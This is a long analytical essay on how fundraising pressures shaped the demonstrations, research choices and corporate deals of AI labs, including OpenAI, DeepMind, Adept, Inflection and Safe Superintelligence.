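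OpenAI could pay for that from donations, but Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year. He thought the lab could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle a wide range of tasks as well as people can, with less than $10 billion of hardware. Ten billion dollars is about 74 times what the donors gave. He called funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control."

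Much of this reasoning came from OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, which it was training a bot to play by having the bot compete against itself. Each experiment on the simpler one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger. The project became OpenAI's best-known demonstration, but it was also one reason the lab needed more money. OpenAI says it learned from the project that it would need far more computing than it had imagined.

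Sutskever's private updates to Musk, a major donor, included some predictions that were far too optimistic. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and he promised to solve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, by the end of August. But he also told Musk that people could beat the Dota bot by playing strangely, and he labelled a video of OpenAI's robot hand as human-controlled. Someone trying to mislead a donor would probably have left those things out, so overconfidence seems a better explanation than deliberate exaggeration.

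### The Dota match and the request to Microsoft

OpenAI timed the bot's public debut for The International, the game's biggest tournament. The default plan was to announce beforehand that the bot had beaten the best one-against-one player, then let people play against it at a terminal. Brockman preferred Musk's suggestion of a match against the best player from the winning team. OpenAI says the bot beat the world's best players at the one-against-one game on 11 August 2017.

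That night Musk wrote to the other founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step: "This is the triggering event." The founders had been discussing a for-profit company since July, and they spent the next six weeks negotiating its terms. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, congratulated Altman the same day. Within weeks Altman asked him for computing power worth about $300 million at list prices for the five-a-side game, predicting "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI."

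These messages are the clearest evidence that OpenAI used a demonstration to raise money. Musk had already approached Nadella in June about 10,000 servers for the Dota project, so the messages don't show that OpenAI needed the win before it could ask. They also don't show that the demonstration persuaded Microsoft, which turned the request down.

Jason Zander, who ran Azure, calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, he wrote that justifying it would take more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently elsewhere. Microsoft's marketing staff also disliked publicity about machines beating humans. Altman then proposed a partnership with Xbox, but the Xbox team wouldn't cover the $35–50 million of computing he wanted. OpenAI used Google's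 computers for the Dota project instead.

By January 2018 Microsoft's senior executives doubted whether they should keep supporting OpenAI. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had visited the lab and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs." But he thought the lab was quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers, and Zander worried that it might take a major innovation to Amazon. The demonstrations may have helped keep Microsoft interested, but they didn't get OpenAI the computing it had asked for.

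Two of the executives had theories about why OpenAI had chosen Dota, but neither suggested that it was to raise money. Shum thought Altman wanted to beat human champions because DeepMind, the lab Google had bought in 2014, had done so. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, suspected that Musk wanted to show people why they should worry about AI.

### Musk leaves

In the negotiations, Musk asked for a majority of the new company's shares, initial control and the job of chief executive. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to that control after he died, and that Musk had said perhaps he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

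Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's terms on 20 September 2017, saying they feared he would end up with absolute control over AGI. They also admitted they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" influence their decisions. Musk replied that he wouldn't give more money until they committed to staying with the non-profit.

Musk's lawyers emphasised that he wanted any new entity to support the non-profit's mission. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* includes call notes in which Musk discussed moving to a for-profit corporation that would remain "essentially" philanthropic. The two accounts differ over his motives, but in both he was considering a for-profit company in 2017.

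After the talks failed, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which OpenAI says would have given it an immediate $1 billion budget. In January 2018 he warned the founders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing.

Brockman emphasized demonstrations in his reply. He wanted OpenAI's software team to combine "algorithm development, public demonstrations, and safety." He counted only two major demonstrations of working AI systems in the previous five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota bot, and told Musk that OpenAI compared well by that measure. OpenAI didn't encourage its researchers to write papers. Demonstrations were therefore a deliberate goal and part of Brockman's case to a donor who was about to leave, although he also wanted to put more effort into safety.

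He reported that potential funders had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments." He wanted 100 staff by the end of 2018, 300 a year later and 900 a year after that. If costs grew as fast as staff, even a large sum would not last long.

Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. That December, Altman sent him an update that promised a final Dota tournament and several robot-hand demonstrations in the first quarter of 2019, then briefly mentioned fast progress on language. Altman said OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied nine days later that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

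If Altman's figure was right, OpenAI had enough money for well over a year when it set up its for-profit company. He may have wanted to sound secure to a former donor, and he preferred not to discuss fundraising details by email. But nothing in the correspondence suggests that OpenAI was about to run out of cash, and the pressure came from the cost of the experiments it wanted to run next.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's billion

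OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. It could sell stakes to investors, but the non-profit governed it and limited their returns to 100 times their investment, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*. An investor who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining."

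Microsoft agreed in July to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest another billion. It received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply the lab's cloud computing. GeekWire reports that Microsoft held 85 per cent of the capital from outside partners, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions. Persuading Microsoft therefore mattered far more than persuading anyone else. If the 85 per cent share includes the full $1 billion, all the other partners together had put in less than $180 million.

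Kevin Scott, who had been sceptical in 2018, now supported the deal. In June 2019 he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted to invest. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's research on large language models more promising than other approaches. Hood expected Microsoft to earn much more from selling computing to OpenAI than from its capped return.

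According to Nadella's deposition, Gates opposed the investment and wanted Microsoft to build its own systems. Nadella said that he and Scott drove the decision. GeekWire's account of the deal mentions no demonstration that changed Gates's mind.

### Whether fundraising shaped the demonstrations

Several of OpenAI's public demonstrations came shortly before important decisions about money:

| Date | Funding | Demonstrations |
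|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | OpenAI asks Microsoft for about $300m of computing | Bot wins at one-against-one Dota 2 |
| January–February 2018 | Microsoft executives question further support; Musk leaves | |
| July–August 2018 | | Robot hand turns a block; team of bots loses two Dota matches to professionals |
| February 2019 | | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company | |
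| April 2019 | | Team of bots beats a professional Dota team twice |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1bn | |

The five-a-side Dota matches also had a research purpose, though their timing in 2019 looks suspicious. Sutskever believed that self-play was a route to AGI, because a system whose opponent improves along with it keeps facing harder problems. Altman planned the final tournament as the end of a line of research on model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without building a model of its environment. Some of the team would then try to solve the one-against-one game again with a different method. The 2019 emails that GeekWire describes don't connect the April win to Microsoft's decision.

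Fundraising explains the robot hand less well. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that within six months the hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls. Altman promised all three tricks for early 2019. Musk was still a possible source of money when he heard these promises, but OpenAI didn't show the hand solving a cube until October 2019, three months after Microsoft had agreed to invest.

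OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write surprisingly humanlike text, but refused to release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications," as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in a 2019 essay. A lab that wanted to prove its progress to everyone would have had good reason to release the full model. Withholding it also annoyed many machine-learning researchers, whose good opinion OpenAI wanted.

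On the other hand, withholding GPT-2 brought headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release," and OpenAI could still show the model privately to a possible investor. The decision may not have hurt the lab's fundraising much. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one commenter supported the decision but thought the announcement was exaggerated. Another pointed out that critics say the same about DeepMind, IBM and the whole field. The emails and testimony contain no evidence that OpenAI held GPT-2 back to raise money.

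GPT-2 is the project most likely to have helped win Microsoft's $1 billion investment, since Nadella later named the GPT line of research as a reason for investing. But this supports the window-dressing theory only weakly, because GPT wasn't the work OpenAI had promoted most heavily to its funders. OpenAI had spent two years promoting Dota and robotics to them, while language took up two sentences in the part of Altman's December 2018 update that OpenAI has published.

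Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people for a February 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. She concluded that competitiveness and "mounting pressure for ever more funding" had eroded the lab's transparency. Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, replied that the article had the tone of a hit piece without revealing anything to justify it. Many of Hao's sources were anonymous, some because they feared retaliation, so their accounts are hard to check.

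In *New book Empire of AI investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*, a PBS interview about her book, Hao said she had found OpenAI very competitive and secretive. She also said it must have had a commercial plan, because it had just received $1 billion from Microsoft. Her observations at the office are therefore stronger evidence about OpenAI after the investment than about how it had chosen its demonstrations beforehand.

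## DeepMind and Adept: selling the lab instead of raising again

OpenAI stayed a separate company in 2019 by taking Microsoft as a strategic investor. In 2013 DeepMind, a London lab, also needed far more money than it could easily raise, and its founders sold the whole company to Google. In 2024 the leaders of Adept, a San Francisco lab, left for Amazon, which licensed Adept's technology without buying the company. People at both labs cited the burden of fundraising as one reason.

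Much of the public record on DeepMind's early finances comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. *Investor relations is shaping the future*, from the newsletter The Breakdown, retells the parts about fundraising. Hassabis gave Mallaby his side more than a decade later, after the sale had made him rich, so his account may make the decision to sell look more purely scientific than it was.

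### DeepMind's search for investors

Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and others. He wanted to "solve intelligence" by combining reinforcement learning with deep learning. A prominent AI researcher told him the idea was "just nonsense," and he had no plan for a product that might earn investors a return.

With no product to sell, Demis Hassabis relied on persuasion. He went to a party at the investor Peter Thiel's home ready to talk about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). Another investor, David Gammon, made the founders pitch to his wife and three sons, who all voted to invest. Hassabis later complained about having to pitch to a fourteen-year-old, but also said he couldn't have started the company without Gammon.

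In December 2010 Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, valuing the company at about $5 million. Thinking Machines later sold only a sixth of its equity for about 870 times as much. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent, according to his comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

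Hassabis hoped to raise $65 million in the third round. The round was nearly complete when Founders Fund went back on a promise to invest $10 million. He found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind came close to missing payroll. "That was deeply scary," he told Mallaby.

Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few people believed in it. By late 2012 he thought it was too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book. A better demonstration might have justified the price, but it would probably have made DeepMind even more mainstream. This is the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, in which a sound project loses an investor for reasons unrelated to its results.

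### The Atari system

By 2013 Hassabis had a better pitch for investors. DeepMind was teaching a system to play games for the Atari 2600, a console many of them had grown up with, and The Breakdown describes this work as the main selling point of the third funding round.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it worked. They gave a neural network the last four screen images, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, along with changes in the score. For each possible move, the network estimates Q, the total reward it can expect from then on. After making a move, it compares its estimate with a target:

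r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is a move available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network to narrow the gap between the estimate and the target. The network usually chooses the move with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks at random to find moves it would otherwise never try.

Consecutive frames look too much alike to be good training material, so the researchers stored the last million frames and trained the network on random samples from them. They used the same network and settings for seven games, except that the system skipped fewer frames in Space Invaders because the blinking lasers were otherwise invisible to it.

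| Game | Best earlier average | DeepMind's average | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The human scores are medians after about two hours of play. DeepMind's system beat the expert on three games and averaged higher scores than earlier learning methods on all seven. The paper claims to outperform all previous approaches on only six, because a program with a hand-built object detector had scored higher in a single game of Space Invaders.

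This was unusually good evidence for a lab to show investors. Other researchers had built the test platform and could run the same games, and DeepMind published the bad scores beside the good ones. But DeepMind chose the seven games, and its claim that it came "close to human performance" on Beam Rider is generous for a score 45 per cent below the expert's. The system played Breakout far better than a person but scored 6 per cent as much as a person on Seaquest, so an investor's impression would have depended on which game they watched. Mnih and colleagues attribute the weak results to those games requiring long-term strategy, which a general intelligence would also need.

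The paper is dated December 2013, so investors in the third round probably heard about the work before most researchers could read it. Google also saw a demonstration before it negotiated the price. There is little sign that these private disclosures drew effort away from research. The Atari project tested the combination of methods on which Hassabis had founded the company, so the demonstration and the research didn't compete for effort as tasks can in Holmström and Milgrom's theory.

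### What Google gave DeepMind

Around the time of the payroll scare, Hassabis received an unsolicited email from Alan Eustace, who was assembling AI teams for Google's co-founder Larry Page. Hassabis told Mallaby that his days were full of "inane conversations" with investors and that he felt his mind was wasting away. Page argued that Hassabis could either spend his career trying to build a company like Google or use Google's resources to build AGI. Mallaby writes that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered more money, but that Hassabis doubted Zuckerberg saw AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

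Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, more than a hundred times its valuation in the 2010 round. Hassabis received $136 million, so he had a financial reason to sell as well as his dislike of fundraising.

Not long afterwards DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff. The $65 million that Hassabis had struggled to raise would have covered three months of staff costs, with nothing left for computers. He had also expected Google to give him a huge amount of computing. Mallaby told Axios in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that he was surprised by how effectively Google and Hassabis had fought back against OpenAI. Axios credits the sale with giving DeepMind a parent company with enormous profits, which its rivals still lack.

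The founders also negotiated safety conditions. By their own later accounts, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. But founders have the most bargaining power before a sale, and the new owner's promises are hard to enforce afterwards. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to buy DeepMind back, with $1 billion from the investor Reid Hoffman, and gave up after three years of legal work because Google wouldn't let them go. Nor did the promise about military use settle the question permanently. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) describes DeepMind's staff as being in a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" by 2026.

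### Adept's demonstration and the Amazon deal

David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, founded Adept in 2022 with researchers from OpenAI and Google. Two of them, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. Adept wanted to build a model that could use any software a person can, which it saw as a practical path to general intelligence. In April 2022 it raised $65 million, an amount that had taken DeepMind three years and a last-minute rescue to raise. The venture firms Greylock and Addition led the round.

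In September 2022, Adept's *ACT-1* presented a model that clicked, typed and scrolled in a web browser in response to written requests. The Decoder described one video in which ACT-1 searched a property site for a house in Houston for a family of four with a budget of $600,000. In another, it carried out a task in the sales software Salesforce that would ordinarily take ten or more clicks. Adept acknowledged that it had sped up the videos and that the model needed corrections, but gave no success rate or benchmark score. Viewers therefore couldn't work out how often the model failed, although they could do so for the Atari system from its published scores.

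Exactly six months later, Adept's *Announcing our Series B* (2023) disclosed a $350 million round led by General Catalyst and Spark Capital. Forbes, citing anonymous sources, put the valuation at at least $1 billion. Vaswani and Parmar had already left to found another company, so investors were paying for more than the names on the transformer paper. The demonstration may have persuaded them, but ChatGPT's release between the two announcements had also made investors keener on AI generally.

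Adept was not strictly a lab without a product. It said it had "happy beta customers" and had deployed its software in important business settings (MediaPost, *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*). But it struggled to win major customers (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024, *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say*). By spring 2024 it was looking for a buyer or partner. Meta decided against a deal (Reuters, 2024, *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts*). Two unnamed sources told Garfinkle and Goldman that Adept had signed a term sheet with Microsoft. Microsoft said it had no intention of buying any part of the company, a denial that didn't rule out hiring its staff.

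On 28 June 2024 Adept announced that Luan, four other co-founders and some of the team were joining Amazon. About 20 employees stayed at Adept, and Amazon licensed its models, agent technology and some datasets. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, Adept said that building both general intelligence and a business product "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models." Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, and training them was the expensive part of the plan.

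Few labs have said so directly that fundraising competes with their work. The statement was also a polite way to announce that Adept couldn't afford its original plan, and it isn't evidence that investors had pushed the lab towards flashier research. After the deal, Adept no longer had to raise money for frontier research, mainly because it had stopped doing it. The remaining staff focused on the business product, using models Adept already had.

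*Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) cites people briefed on the deal, who said that investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put in and that Adept would receive about $25 million. If Amazon paid both sums, it spent around $440 million. Some of Albergotti's sources said Luan oversaw the repayment.

Inflection AI, which Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind, made a similar deal with Microsoft three months earlier. Its free chatbot, Pi, had failed to keep a growing audience. Microsoft hired almost the whole team in March 2024 and reportedly paid $650 million, which a spokesperson said was needed to make investors whole and prevent lawsuits over trade secrets. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the CMA, the British competition regulator, describes a licence, a waiver of legal claims over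 the hiring, and a larger line of credit for what remained of Inflection. According to one submission to the regulator, the deal let the former team continue its work with Microsoft's financial resources.

### A floor under the losses

Deals like these limit what investors can lose. Suppose an investor expects a successful lab to return ten times the money. If a failed lab returns nothing, the investment breaks even on average when the chance of success is one in ten. If selling a failed lab recovers half the money, it breaks even at about one in nineteen. This lets investors back stranger research, but it also gives them less reason to check it carefully.

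The floor that a sale provides can also make founders less anxious. In the earlier model of visible and hidden work, the first lab gets nothing if it fails to refinance, and it puts 60 per cent of its effort into visible results. If a buyer would give the founders a payoff of 0.4 after a failed round, compared with 1 for staying in business, the visible share falls to 40 per cent. But buyers judge researchers partly by the work they have seen. If the payoff is instead 0.4 times the visible share, the lab goes back to 60 per cent, because visible results then improve both its chance of refinancing and its payoff from a sale.

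In practice the floor depends on the researchers. Albergotti argues that Amazon wanted Adept's people and had little interest in its models or sales business, so it could have hired the best of them with large bonuses. In his view, Adept's founders arranged the refund partly because employees who might start companies later didn't want to leave their backers with nothing. If a lab's best people leave one at a time, there may be no team left for a buyer to pay for. Investors have some bargaining power, since Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders for the waiver, but no contract obliged Amazon or Microsoft to make an offer.

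Regulators could also block the deals that let a lab's investors recover their money. The CMA decided that hiring a team can count as a merger even if the buyer takes no other assets, although it allowed the Inflection deal. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated that deal and sent Amazon questions about Adept. The amounts investors would need to recover have also grown. Refunding everything that Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised would cost about $8 billion, more than twelve times what Microsoft paid for Inflection, though any unspent cash would reduce that amount.

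Venture funds "need big returns, not refunds," as Albergotti writes. A few very large successes have to pay for their failures, so even a full refund is a poor result. Adept's later investors had their money tied up for more than a year and made nothing on it.

### The buyers' own pressure

Amazon had commercial reasons to want Adept's team quickly. Rohit Prasad, who ran its AGI group, told staff in a memo that the licence would speed up Amazon's plans for software agents, and that Adept's expertise suited its aim of giving customers "practical AI solutions." He also put Luan in charge of an existing automation team. Adept said its founders would still pursue "useful general intelligence" at Amazon, according to Verdict, but they had joined a company trying to dispel the impression that it had fallen behind in AI.

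Selling to Google removed the pressure on DeepMind to raise money. The lab no longer risked missing payroll if an investor changed his mind. For years Google paid for research that brought in little revenue, including AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind still had tensions with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, around 2017, according to *Book review*.

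Pressure to release competitive products eventually took its place. An update to Gemini, Google's main AI model, was due in June 2026 but still hadn't appeared on 5 August, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). That day Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the second author of the Atari paper, took charge and now reports directly to Pichai. Sen writes that employees saw this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. An independent DeepMind would probably have faced the same competition from OpenAI and Anthropic while also having to raise billions, so the sale isn't the only cause of this pressure.

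Google's money hasn't protected DeepMind from competition for staff either. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that people were leaving because of low morale, large cash offers, and shares in rivals that had yet to go public. On the day of Hassabis's announcement, Jeff Dean and several colleagues left to start Discovery Loop, which needs its own investors. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Google would be one of them.

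## Safe Superintelligence: showing results only to investors

The leaders of DeepMind and Adept stopped raising money by joining a larger company. Ilya Sutskever could have done the same in 2025. He had left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that Meta had offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He refused, and Gross left to work at Meta. SSI has stayed independent and persuaded investors to keep funding it without showing the public any results.

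### Three rounds and two totals

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn | SSI gave the amount, unnamed sources the valuation |
| April 2025 | $2bn | $32bn | Press reports |
| July 2026 | $5bn | None published | The companies announced the deal, unnamed sources gave the amount |

If the first two valuations include the new cash, SSI sold 20 per cent of the company in the first round and 6.25 per cent in the second. Its original shareholders therefore gave up only a quarter of it for $3 billion. The first investors' shares rose sixfold on paper in about seven months, although SSI had published nothing that could explain the increase. Investors may have seen private results, or they may have become willing to pay more for a lab run by Sutskever.

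Reports disagree about the total. Singh cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion, which matches the sum of the three rounds. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* lists the same three amounts. The Insider's Russian article *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* says SSI had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia's investment, which also suggests a total of at least $8 billion.

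Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives the lower figure, $7 billion, but probably leaves out the first $1 billion. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* seems to make the same omission when it puts SSI's earlier fundraising at about $2 billion. The better total is $8 billion, although more than 60 per cent of it comes from an amount that neither Nvidia nor SSI has confirmed.

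It isn't clear whether the 2026 deal changed SSI's valuation. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) gives $32 billion, and The Decoder says investors last valued the company at roughly $30 billion. Both figures appear to come from the 2025 round. Nvidia may have agreed a new price or bought a security that converts into shares at a price set later. At an unchanged pre-money valuation of $32 billion, $5 billion would buy 13.5 per cent of SSI. At $100 billion, it would buy less than 5 per cent. Without the price, outsiders can't tell how much more Nvidia thought SSI was worth after another 15 months of secret research.

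### Why SSI looked insulated

SSI's founders wanted to keep commercial pressure away from its research. They announced one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and said the company would "scale in peace." According to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SSI then published no research for two years. For most of that time, its website had little more than a mission statement and a page for job applicants. SSI had no product or demonstration to improve, and investors had no benchmark score to compare with a rival's.

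Gross told Reuters in September 2024, when SSI raised its first $1 billion, that the company needed investors who supported its mission and would let it spend a couple of years on research and development before bringing anything to market. The next investors paid a much higher price seven months later, and the Nvidia deal followed about 15 months after that.

The 15 months between rounds are only limited evidence of patience, because a lab with fast-growing costs could have the same interval. In the earlier example, a lab with $2 billion and costs that triple every year could wait about 14 months before it had to start pitching again.

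SSI's small staff is better evidence. Before Nvidia invested, the company had only about 50 employees and had raised some $60 million for each of them. If SSI didn't borrow and still had money left in July 2026, it had spent less than $1.6 billion a year on average since its first round, and possibly far less.

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that SSI's $3 billion went further than it seemed to. He said larger rivals use much of their computing to serve customers and also need salespeople, engineers and researchers to work on products, so their research budgets are much closer to SSI's than total funding suggests. He added that a lab doesn't need the largest possible computer to test a new idea. He thought SSI had enough computing to convince itself and others that its approach was right.

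Sutskever was less firm about waiting to release anything. He still saw merit in going straight to superintelligence, because a lab that stays out of the market avoids the difficult trade-offs of competing. But he said SSI might release something sooner, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because people might benefit from seeing and using powerful AI before then. Neither reason involves raising money. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, he said it was concentrating on research and that the answer would become clear later.

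This is good evidence that SSI had unusual freedom from its investors until at least late 2025. But Sutskever judged whether SSI had enough computing power partly by whether it could convince other people. Once the research worked on a small scale, SSI would need a much larger computer, and someone would have to pay for it.

### Nvidia's investment

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced a long-term partnership with SSI, which it entered after SSI gave it "rare access" to its closely guarded research (NVIDIA, 2026). The announcement doesn't disclose what the access involved. Nvidia's engineers could have tested a model and inspected its code, or SSI could have shown them a selection of graphs.

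The deal came together within weeks, Reuters reported, citing two people briefed on it. One person said Nvidia was buying $5 billion of equity, an amount Bloomberg had reported earlier. In a few weeks, experts can question researchers and repeat small experiments, but they can't reproduce two years of work, so Nvidia must have taken much of it on trust.

The chips in the deal are from Nvidia's newest computing platform, Vera Rubin. The joint announcement gives no deadline for the tenfold increase in SSI's computing, but in a post on X, which Dina quotes, SSI promises it within 12 months. SSI will also help Nvidia develop its current and future platforms.

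Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up." He presumably meant that an idea had worked well enough in small experiments to justify larger ones. According to The Decoder, he also said the research concerned overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. He didn't say what SSI had measured or how much the results had improved with more computing power.

SSI would depend more on new money if its computing spending grew tenfold. SSI hasn't published what it spends, so the table shows how long $5 billion would pay for computing at three assumed starting levels. In the last column, spending rises steadily to ten times its starting level over a year and then stays there.

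| Computing cost before the deal | $5bn lasts with no growth | $5bn lasts with tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| $100m a year | 50 years | 5.6 years |
| $300m a year | 17 years | 2.3 years |
| $500m a year | 10 years | 1.6 years |

These figures leave out salaries and any cash from the earlier rounds. They also use the same cost per unit of computing for the new chips, which should do more work per dollar, so SSI's costs would probably grow less than tenfold. Still, in the second and third rows the lab goes from having money for at least a decade to needing another round within about two years. SSI's freedom came partly from its small scale, which it is now giving up.

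As at OpenAI in 2018, nothing suggests that SSI was about to run out of money. It wanted to run experiments it couldn't yet afford, but it could presumably have turned down a bad offer.

### How Nvidia can earn its money back

According to Globes, SSI will probably repay Nvidia's investment by buying its chips. If SSI spent $4 billion of the $5 billion on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia kept 70 per cent of that after production costs, Nvidia would get $2.8 billion back, reducing the net cost of its shares to $2.2 billion. A venture fund that paid $5 billion for the same shares would break even only if they kept their full value, while Nvidia could break even if they lost more than half.

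The advantage disappears if Nvidia could have sold the same systems to another customer. But SSI had mainly used Google's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, so Nvidia won a customer from a competitor. Globes reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, is also an SSI shareholder. Competition between the two chipmakers for its orders may help SSI bargain for money and computing power.

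Nvidia has also invested in Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, and the Thinking Machines investment came with a plan to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Its investment in SSI is therefore weaker evidence about the research than one by an investor with nothing to sell to the lab. But Nvidia could sell its chips to many customers without investing $5 billion in one of them, so it probably found something promising in SSI.

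### An audience of one

To get Nvidia's money, SSI had to impress Nvidia, but not journalists, the public or most AI researchers. This could be good for the research because, as in the earlier model of visible and hidden work, an investor who examines the research directly gives the lab less reason to build demonstrations that teach it nothing. SSI can also keep its ideas from competitors.

Outsiders learn much less from a private disclosure than from a public one. Xataka argues that Nvidia wouldn't have invested so much unless it was reasonably certain that SSI's work was promising. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many other investors declined.

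For example, suppose a project has an even chance of being good, and expert investors accept 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. If a lab shows the project to one investor and that investor accepts, the chance that it is good rises to 80 per cent. If the lab shows it to five investors who judge independently, and at least one accepts, the chance is only about 60 per cent. The public announcement could be identical in both cases. There is no evidence that anyone refused SSI in 2026, but a private refusal would be easy to keep quiet.

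Nvidia may have looked for failures that SSI didn't show it, but it hasn't published its findings. Other researchers can't test the claim that the work deserves ten times more computing, and later investors can't use Nvidia's findings unless SSI or Nvidia shares them.

Outsiders also can't tell whether capability or safety results persuaded Nvidia. The joint announcement describes the goal as "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence," which covers both. The quotations from Sutskever and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are about scaling up and new breakthroughs, and neither mentions a safety test. But SSI tries to advance capability and safety together, so the same experiment might have been evidence for both. Nvidia could have invested because the system learned faster or was easier to control, or because SSI promised to use Nvidia's chips.

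The announcement doesn't show whether Nvidia cared mainly about capability or control. The difference matters because investors reward whatever persuades them. If Nvidia cared mainly about capability, secrecy would spare SSI from making public demonstrations, but SSI would still have an incentive to produce capability results before the next round. Fundraising could instead have rewarded SSI's safety work if Nvidia cared about control.

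SSI's investors have also started to build public anticipation. In early August 2026, according to 机器之心, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the lab planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had access to a new model from a lab he didn't name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. Both firms would benefit if excitement about SSI raised the price of its next round.

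Other accounts of the model are rumours. One commentator said he had heard, without confirmation, that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. Globes reports speculation that SSI's model changes its own weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, as it reads a document. The AI consultant Uri Eliabayev told Globes that such a model might adapt well to each user, but that constant learning could also change it in unexpected ways. If so, the results of a safety test that Nvidia saw in July might no longer apply to the model a few months later.

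Globes also reports that some SSI investors are believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. This is the most direct claim that SSI isn't insulated from investor pressure, but Globes doesn't name a source or identify the investors. Baker's comments show that at least one investor expected a release, but not that any investor demanded one.

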